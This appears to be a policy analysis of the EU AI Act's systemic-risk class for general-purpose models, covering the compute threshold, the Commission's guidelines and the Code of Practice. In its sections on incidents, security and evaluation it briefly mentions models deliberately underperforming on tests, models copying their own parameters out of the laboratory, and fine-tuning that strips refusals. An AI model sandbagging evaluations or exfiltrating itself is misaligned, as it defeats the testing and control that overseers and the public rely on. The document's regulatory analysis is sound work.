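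The governments openly wanted European companies to do well in what they called the global race of AI. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reported that the French developer Mistral AI was complaining loudly about the cost of compliance. The governments' paper does not mention Mistral or any other company, so any influence Mistral had on the governments is inferred.

France, Germany and Italy opposed tiers even though these would have spared most European developers. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the governments feared customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large, mostly American ones.

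The three governments' claim about where risk lies holds for a hiring tool, because nobody suffers discrimination until an employer uses it. The claim is much weaker for a model that can help with an attack, because any of its many users might attempt one. The governments partly accepted this, since they also wanted codes to keep models secure against abuse. But waiting for repeated breaches before imposing sanctions would still have been a poor way to deal with catastrophic risks. That approach makes sense if each breach does limited damage, but sanctions imposed after an engineered pandemic may come too late to correct much.

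The paper stalled the talks. A meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models because of the three governments' opposition, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

### The December deal

The last trilogue began on 6 December and ran for three days. After the first day, negotiators had reportedly agreed to base the rules for models on the computing power used to train them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*.

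Kutterer uses a leaked draft of 7 December to describe the result. Parliament got binding duties for every general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which became a separate class, also had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The three governments got codes of practice that providers could use to show compliance, although a provider that ignored the codes would have to show the Commission that it complied by other means.

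Kutterer thinks the Act is still risk-based, because systemic risks by their nature are not confined to one use. That seems right. The three governments treated "risk-based" as meaning "use-based", but use is only one way to locate a risk.

### Why negotiators chose compute

In its October note, the Spanish presidency explained that the duties were meant for models with capabilities beyond the state of the art, but that nobody had reliable tools to predict or measure those capabilities, so researchers had turned to proxies such as training compute. The presidency admitted that the evidence came only from very recent work on language models, and that the figure would need updating as models became more efficient.

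For this reason it proposed a presumption rather than a fixed rule. A provider whose model exceeded the threshold could try to show that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, the AI Office could include a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from scientists. The final law keeps both routes in some form.

Another advantage, according to Bruegel, is that the compute needed to train a model is known in advance. If the trigger were a test score, a provider might learn of its duties only after finishing the model, and would have a reason to do badly on the test.

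The European AI Forum rejected compute as a criterion altogether, claiming that it has no correlation with capabilities. But more compute generally does bring more capability, and the Forum also mistook FLOP for a measure of a chip's speed. It had a stronger case when it warned that a numerical limit would need constant updating and would be easy to get around.

Kutterer makes a more careful version of this objection. In 2023, smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones. She expected this trend to continue, so that a fixed limit would catch fewer of the models it was meant for. If two laboratories produced equally capable models, one with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other, thanks to better data, with 6 × 10^24, the presumption would apply only to the first.

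### Why 10^25

The documents are much less helpful here. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed limits from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The lowest would cover a model with a billion parameters trained on about 170 billion tokens of text, already a small model in 2023. The highest is 100,000 times the lowest.

The October note gave no number but suggested a figure matching the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that the law would cover the most advanced models when it took effect. On 28 November the presidency circulated a full legal text that set the threshold at 10^26, in a second note also called *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). By the time of the December deal, the threshold was 10^25. No public document from the negotiations appears to explain the change.

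Kutterer points to an earlier use of 10^26 in a prominent July 2023 paper on managing the risks of frontier models, which gave it as an example of a simple rule for finding models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The US executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 also used the figure, requiring developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold at 10^23. The presidency's November draft used the same general figure of 10^26, but this does not prove that it came from the order.

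The most likely explanation for the lower threshold is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Outside researchers later estimated its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the American one. A threshold of 10^26 might have left the new class empty on the day of the deal, whereas 10^25 covered GPT-4, the model that had first alarmed lawmakers. Kutterer likewise reads the definition of high-impact capabilities as a rough attempt to capture the frontier models of the time. The GPT-4 explanation is still an inference, and it fits poorly with the October note, which addressed models that did not yet exist.

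Negotiators may also have widened the systemic-risk class in return for lighter duties outside it, though nobody involved seems to have confirmed this publicly. The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it using standardised methods. In the December deal, as Kutterer describes it, this duty applied only to the systemic-risk class.

Surprisingly, the EU attached heavier duties to a lower threshold than the United States did. The American order asked mainly for information, which costs little to provide, and only from developers of models trained with more compute than any then known. The EU required developers to assess and reduce risks, which costs much more, and set its threshold ten times lower. The order also had a separate threshold for models trained on biological data, which was more closely tied to a particular catastrophe than the EU's single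 threshold for all dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's threshold remained, and governments and companies later pressed for a higher one.

### How "systemic risk" reached AI

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. If a bank fails and cannot repay what it owes to a second bank, the second can fail too, and frightened customers can then withdraw their money from a third that was sound. The danger lies in the links between the banks, and someone who inspected each bank separately could miss it.

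*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces how the idea of systemic risk entered policy through the Lamfalussy Report of 1990 and a 1998 directive on payment systems. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up a board to watch for systemic risk. The board's founding regulation defines this risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

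The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applied the term "systemic risk" to online platforms such as Facebook. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and reduce systemic risks. The law lists four kinds without defining the term: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Systemic risk here depends mainly on how many people a platform reaches, rather than on how its failure would spread to other companies.

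The AI Act changed the meaning of systemic risk again. The Spanish presidency's October note still had a layer for widely used systems, with the same threshold of 45 million users. The November draft dropped that layer, but a model could be placed in the systemic-risk class if it had 10,000 business users. The final deal made a model's capabilities the main test, and reach was only one of the factors the Commission could consider.

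Hacker and colleagues argue that using training compute to identify systemic risk contradicts decades of research in which such risk comes from interactions. If hundreds of employers and lenders rely on the same modest model, one bias in it could shut the same people out of jobs and loans across a whole country, even if the model is far below the compute threshold. They think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act.

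They are right about the history of the term, and their example describes a real gap. For catastrophic misuse, however, capability is a better guide than reach. Kutterer cites a study of Russian disinformation, written for the Commission, which found that more dangerous content needs a smaller audience to become a systemic risk. Workable instructions for spreading a deadly pathogen might need to reach only one person.

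The drafts still used the older meanings of systemic risk. The presidency's November draft defined it in terms of serious harm to the economy and society, including national security and public health. According to Kutterer, the December text added fundamental rights, and its preamble listed discriminatory and false content as well as easier weapons development and models that copy themselves. Negotiators had therefore created a class for the most capable models but defined its risks partly by the concerns of platform law, many of which apply equally to smaller models.

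## 2024–2025: How a model is classed as posing systemic risk

The final Act defines the new class in three consecutive points of Article 3:

- **General-purpose model (point 63).** This is the versatile kind of model already described. In the Act's words, it "displays significant generality".
- **High-impact capabilities (point 64).** These match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
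- **Systemic risk (point 65).** This is a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on the model.

None of the three contains a number or names a particular danger, so a laboratory could not tell from Article 3 alone whether its new model was in the class. Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII set out the procedure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025, fill in many of the details. They do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission intends to base its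 enforcement on them.

The European Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in 2026. Their download page still gives the date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but this is probably a mistake, because the threshold it reports is the one in the 2025 text.

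### Which models are general-purpose

The Commission thought listing the capabilities that make a model general was unworkable, so its guidelines use training compute here too. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Under one of the Act's recitals, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as general, and training a model of that size takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.

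The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. Shortly before the duties took effect, the research group Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be (The Stack, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

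A small model trained on a lot of data can exceed the compute threshold while a larger model trained on less data falls below it. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The compute threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the weather is not general-purpose, no matter how much compute was used to train it. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if, exceptionally, it handles a wide range of tasks.

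Only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk, which matters for catastrophic risk. By the reasoning of the weather example, a model that only designs proteins or viruses would fall outside the class, however useful it might be to a bioterrorist. The Act has no equivalent of the American order's lower threshold for biological models.

### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act calls for capabilities to be evaluated with suitable tools, such as benchmarks, but the Commission had not yet specified any when it published the guidelines. The presumption in Article 51(2) is therefore very important. It treats a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the figure from the December 2023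 deal, as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, put the number of models above the threshold at around twenty-five.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published the numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for language models gives:

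6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold, so the presumption applies. The guidelines allow a 30% error in such estimates, but a figure 30% lower would still exceed the threshold, at about 2.7 × 10^25. Meta has until August 2027 to bring this model into compliance because it was on the market before August 2025.

A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines assume a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a share of one half. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about €11 million at an illustrative rental price of €2 per chip-hour. The threshold therefore also excludes most firms that could not afford serious safety testing,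 although the Act's justification for it is that compute indicates capability.

### What compute counts

A provider must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. This includes pre-training (the initial training on a large amount of data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), except where the synthetic data are publicly accessible. A laboratory that generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for generating all 100. If it merges two models, it must count the compute used to train both.

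When counting training compute, the provider may leave out evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments, and research that only taught its staff how to train models better. Leaving out safety tests is sensible because counting them would give a provider just below the threshold a reason to test less.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large parent model, and leaving out the parent's compute is harder to defend. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model that learns from a parent trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model is below the threshold even if it performs nearly as well as its parent. Its status is less clear if the same company made both, because the guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

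### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training begins. The notification must give this estimate to two significant figures ("3.8 × 10^25" for Llama) and explain how the provider calculated it. The AI Office can therefore learn about a powerful model months before its release, which is an advantage if the model turns out to be dangerous.

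Under Article 52(2), the provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or predicted benchmark scores, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the arguments, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

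A provider that notifies before training has to argue from forecasts, because the model does not exist yet. The guidelines do not mention a second opportunity to argue its case if the finished model turns out much weaker than predicted.

Safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refuses still has the capability, and the Commission says the provider must keep assessing and reducing the risk. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, so a model with near-perfect safeguards might not belong in the class. The Commission's reading is better for severe dangers, because someone may later find a way around the safeguards, and a provider whose model had left the class would no longer have a duty to check.

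More strangely, the rebuttal compares the model with other models. Under the guidelines, high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level, and the Commission will assess whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in 2025 that is near the frontier and can help someone attack a power grid. In 2028, another laboratory releases an equally capable model, but by then the best models are far ahead. The second laboratory has a good argument for leaving the class, even though its model could help with the same attack. Power grids may have better defences by 2028, but those defences are not part of the test.

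Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" and expect older models to lose their classification as newer ones arrive. The guidelines describe no such automatic exit, so an older model could remain classified even if its equally dangerous successor is not.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including:

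- the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data
- the compute, cost, time or energy that training took
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results, autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- the number of business users and other registered users.

A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, a figure unchanged since the 2023 drafts.

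Carey complains that it is unclear whether the Commission must consider every criterion and how it should weigh them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a court would probably leave the weighing to the Commission. A bigger weakness is that none of the criteria directly measures how much harm a model could do, and most describe its size, abilities or popularity.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 mentions equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities, and Recital 111 treats reach as a separate ground. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A model with modest capabilities doesn't meet that definition even if thousands of companies rely on it, so its provider would have a decent case against designation.

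The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". It has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). One ground for an alert is a suspicion that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This ground is more directly tied to danger than any other part of the procedure. If the panel learned that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it could send an alert despite the low training compute. The Commission would still have to decide whether to act.

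The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, after it passed 45 million monthly users in the EU (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). This was not a systemic-risk classification under the AI Act.

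That decision may still affect the duties under the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues point to Recital 118, which suggests that a model embedded in a very large platform or search engine should be presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, because the Digital Services Act already requires risk management. The presumption does not hold if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Help with building biological weapons is probably such a risk, since that law mainly concerns content, rights, elections and users' well-being.

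### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

Adjusting the threshold to reflect "the state of the art" could mean lowering it or raising it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the leading laboratories also keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers models further and further behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The case for raising it may be stronger if the aim is to follow the frontier. Algorithmic progress matters more if the aim is to catch every model that can do a particular kind of serious harm, because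 those models can do just as much harm after better ones appear.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune models that others developed. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

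A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens. If the company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels.

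The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones. The relative threshold also spares the thousands of small firms that adapt a model to their own business, which is reasonable because most of them do nothing dangerous.

The one-third test is much less suitable for finding the modifications that most increase the risk of a catastrophe. Training Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of laboratory protocols would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the original compute, but could make the model much more useful to someone planning an attack. A similarly small amount of training might remove its refusals. The Commission could argue that the change in systemic risk was significant anyway, because the test is only indicative, but the company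 that modified the model would have had good reason to think it was exempt.

If a company passes the test, its ordinary duties cover only the modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company takes on all the extra duties.

### The duties on either side of the line

The table compares two closed models, one just below the compute threshold and one just above it, assuming that the Commission has not designated the first and that the provider of the second has not rebutted the presumption. The first four duties come from Article 53 and apply to general-purpose models of any size, although many open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the first two. The notification duty comes from Article 52, and the last four duties come from Article 55.

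| Duty | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
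| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | Yes |

The duties that apply to both models mainly help copyright holders and other companies, such as a start-up that needs to know what a model can do before building a product on it. But they do not require the provider of the smaller model to find out whether the model could help someone kill many people.

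The extra duties all begin at the same threshold. The provider of the larger model used only about a fifth more compute, but it must meet every duty in the lower half of the table. Given the 30% margin of error, two engineers estimating the same model's compute in good faith could place it on different sides of the threshold.

The Act has no class above systemic risk, so a model trained with 10^27 FLOP has the same list of duties as one trained with 1.1 × 10^25. The burden can still differ, because under the guidelines measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks". A provider that finds its model can design new toxins should therefore do far more than one whose model fails every test of such abilities. Article 55 does not specify how much more, and the Code of Practice was meant to settle this, among other things.

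Some of the extra duties are clearly relevant to catastrophic risk. The Commission counts serious security breaches as incidents that providers must report, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the laboratory ("self-exfiltration"). A model that escaped this way might hurt nobody at first, so if providers had to report only deaths and other completed harms, the warning would come too late.

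Under the guidelines, providers of models intended for the market should also assess risks from the start of pre-training and throughout the model's life. A model can count as being on the market without a public release if a company relies on it internally to provide a service to others. But the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, so a laboratory that keeps its most capable model for its own research may have no duties for it, even though a loss of control could begin in that laboratory.

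The guidelines contain no estimate of what the extra duties cost, and the Commission's 2021 estimates covered only high-risk systems, before the systemic-risk class existed. It is therefore difficult to judge whether the jump in duties at the threshold is excessive. An evaluation costing €500,000 would be about 4.5% of the illustrative €11 million computing bill for a model at the threshold, and a much smaller share for a model trained with a hundred times more compute.

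### Which dangers the definition covers

The dangers listed in Recital 110 include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital also lists discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. Read alone, it suggests that the class covers both catastrophe and most everyday concerns about AI.

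A recital helps interpret a law but does not override it, and the definition in Article 3(65) is narrower. It requires the risk to have a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues think this requirement is a poor fit for discrimination or the erosion of public debate, which can be serious without appearing in economic figures. They prefer to read the EU market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, although the phrase could be read as limited to commercial interests. They note that the definition itself lists harm to fundamental rights as a source of market impact.

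The dispute matters little for catastrophes, since an engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure would devastate the market on either reading. Catastrophes fit less well with the requirement that the risk can spread across the value chain, because one person with one copy of a model might be enough to cause one. But a dangerous capability does pass from a model into the products that companies build on it, and a court would probably accept that this meets the requirement.

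The harder question is what it means for a risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues describe three possible readings:

- **A kind of danger that only the most advanced models pose.** This would empty the definition, because older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and even bioterrorism.
- **A level of danger that is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** Older models may give a would-be attacker some help with a biological weapon, but the risk is systemic if the newest models give much more.
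- **A danger from any capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it.** Since the most advanced models generate text, large-scale discrimination through generated text could then be a systemic risk.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the reading based on the level of danger prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and it fits Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities. The third reading fits badly with Article 51, which uses benchmarks and compute to identify advanced capabilities, because writing text is not an advanced capability in this sense.

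Suppose an amateur would have a one in 100,000 chance of making a working biological weapon with an older model's help, and a one in 1,000 chance with a new model's help. The new model makes success 100 times as likely, so the risk is specific to it. Now suppose both models wrongly reject 3% of qualified job applicants from a minority group. Those rejections could harm far more people in an ordinary year, but the risk is not systemic in the Act's sense because the new model adds nothing to it.

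On this reading, the definition suits catastrophic misuse better than everyday discrimination, but it can still fail to cover catastrophic misuse if dangerous capabilities spread. Once many mid-range models give the amateur a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the newest models may add little. The risk could then stop being specific to the newest models just when the most people have access to the dangerous capabilities.

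Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the decision about who bears the extra duties, which the Act treats as one question. The law would first define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, then state openly that the extra duties apply only above a certain level of compute, capability or company size. Lawmakers could defend this limit as a way to spare small firms or focus enforcement, without implying that everything below it is safe. The proposal seems right, and it would make the limit easier to criticise, because critics could ask whether it was meant to track danger or to save money.

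### Carey's argument about uncertainty

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, raises the more basic objection that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is a proxy for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, rather than a description of a known danger. Lawmakers did not know which harms to expect, so they created a category and left its content to be decided later. The compute threshold determines when a laboratory has duties, but not which harm those duties should prevent. The definition of high-impact capabilities is similarly circular, since it refers only to what the best models can do at the time.

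He adds that every revision of the threshold will have to look back at models that already exist, although its purpose is to deal with future ones. He also warns that expert opinion can change after a law has relied on it. His example is the EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to protect the stock by letting small fish escape. Experts later questioned this because catching the largest fish removed the ones most likely to have large offspring.

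Carey also thinks the class abandons proportionality, because a general-purpose model is either in it or not, whereas the Act sorts AI systems into several tiers. He objects that the class is meant to provide legal certainty and safety but provides neither. He does not conclude that general-purpose models should go unregulated.

Carey is right that the threshold does not identify a danger, but uncertainty can be a good reason for a duty. If nobody knows whether a new model could help to cause a pandemic, it is reasonable to make its developer find out, and testing is much less restrictive than a ban. Uncertainty justifies the duties to evaluate models and report incidents better than it justifies expensive precautions against harms that no test has shown to be plausible. Article 55 places all of these duties on every provider in the class. But if the precautions are proportionate to the risk,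 a provider whose tests find little should have little more to do, and the division into two classes would be less crude than Carey suggests.

His point about models and systems is harder to answer. A company might connect a systemic-risk model to software that orders DNA and runs laboratory equipment. The model's provider has to consider such foreseeable uses but may not know that this product exists. The company that built it does know, but unless the product falls into the high-risk tier, the Act does not require the company to assess whether customers could use it to make a pathogen.

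## 2024–2025: The Code of Practice and the risks it names

Outside experts wrote the Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025, partly to settle how thoroughly providers of systemic-risk models must carry out their duties under Article 55.

### Drafting, legal effect and signatories

The AI Office chose thirteen experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, among the selection criteria. About 1,000 stakeholders from industry, academia, civil society and governments took part in the working groups and workshops.

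The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. Participants sent 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The Act called for a final version by 2 May 2025, but the Code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for models took effect. The third draft had sixteen commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. The final Code has ten, all in its Safety and Security chapter. Two shorter chapters, on transparency and copyright, are relevant to every general-purpose model.

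Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign and follow it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance by other means.

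Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory has broken the Act. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would offer more protection. When the European Commission (2024) invited participants to help draw up the Code, it said that following such a standard should give providers a presumption of conformity.

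The Commission lists 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Mistral had complained about the cost of compliance in 2023. Many of the other signatories are small companies that probably have no model near the compute threshold, so the safety chapter hardly concerns them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

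xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore accepted the part of the Code that deals with catastrophic risk and rejected the parts on documentation and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Meta still had not signed a year later.

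### One dangerous capability, step by step

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set the chapter out as a procedure. As an example, suppose a laboratory is training a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon.

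The laboratory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk in all its models. The framework sets out when the laboratory will run tests, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. It also includes an estimate of when a model will exceed the highest level of danger the laboratory's models have reached. The laboratory must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

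The leading companies already had documents of this kind. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the Code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The Code turns a company's own policy into a document that it must show to a regulator and review at least once a year.

Next, the laboratory identifies the systemic risks that its model poses. Every signatory has to assess four "specified systemic risks":

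- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

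The laboratory must consider the biological risk even if it built the model to write software. It has to develop scenarios for how the harm might happen. For example, an amateur might ask for help over several weeks, one innocent-looking question at a time.

The laboratory then analyses the risk. It reviews what is already known, such as how much help people can get from other models, and evaluates its own model. It can run a human uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Suppose 100 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, half with the model and half with only a search engine. If 15 of the 50 with the model succeed and 5 of the 50 without it do, the model has tripled the success rate.

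Evaluators must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help out of the model. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The laboratory also estimates the probability and severity of the harm, but can do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", rather than numbers.

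It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For biological weapons, they might be:

1. The model gives a novice no more help than a search engine.
2. The model helps a novice past some of the steps at which most novices fail.
3. The model can guide a novice through the whole process.

At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The laboratory also needs a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It might therefore treat a model near the top of the second tier as if it had reached the third. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing the model or release it only if it finds the risks acceptable.

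If the risk is too high, the laboratory can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or limit access to vetted users. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, and the laboratory must take account of how it releases the model when choosing them. For example, a filter on the laboratory's servers has no effect on copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

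The laboratory also has to protect the model's parameters, because a thief could run the model without any filter. Its security measures must be able to stop a group with roughly the abilities of ten experienced professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They must also cover insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. A hostile state could spend far more, but the laboratory has to plan for one only if it expects such an attack. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little.

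By the time of release, the laboratory gives the AI Office a Model Report. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* compares these reports to the system cards that companies already publish with new models. In the report, the laboratory presents its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. If the Office believes the laboratory is acting in good faith, the laboratory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report without delay.

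### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides the work inside the company into four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. One way to comply is to give the monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. In the example, the head of product might want to launch before a competitor does, so it helps if the person checking the biological tests is not responsible for the launch.

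The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) considers how to interpret this commitment. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it finds most needs clarifying, and provides a detailed checklist. It also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

The report applies proportionality together with *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The two principles can conflict. A laboratory with thirty staff might argue that four separate roles are excessive, but if one person both builds the model and monitors its risks, the monitoring may accomplish little.

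### When the work increases or decreases

The third draft set out the usual three steps of proportionality and, on that basis, called for stricter measures for higher risk tiers and for uncertain risks of severe harm. It treated the provider's size separately, as does the final chapter. One recital there scales the assessment, especially the detail of documentation and reporting, to the risk, and another allows simpler compliance for small firms.

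During development, a laboratory can run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points chosen in advance. For instance, it might test the model on biology each time the training compute doubles. It can carry on if the scores stay low, but if they jump, it has to look more closely or do the full assessment. It must do a full assessment before release in any case, but it can reuse any parts of an earlier one that are still valid.

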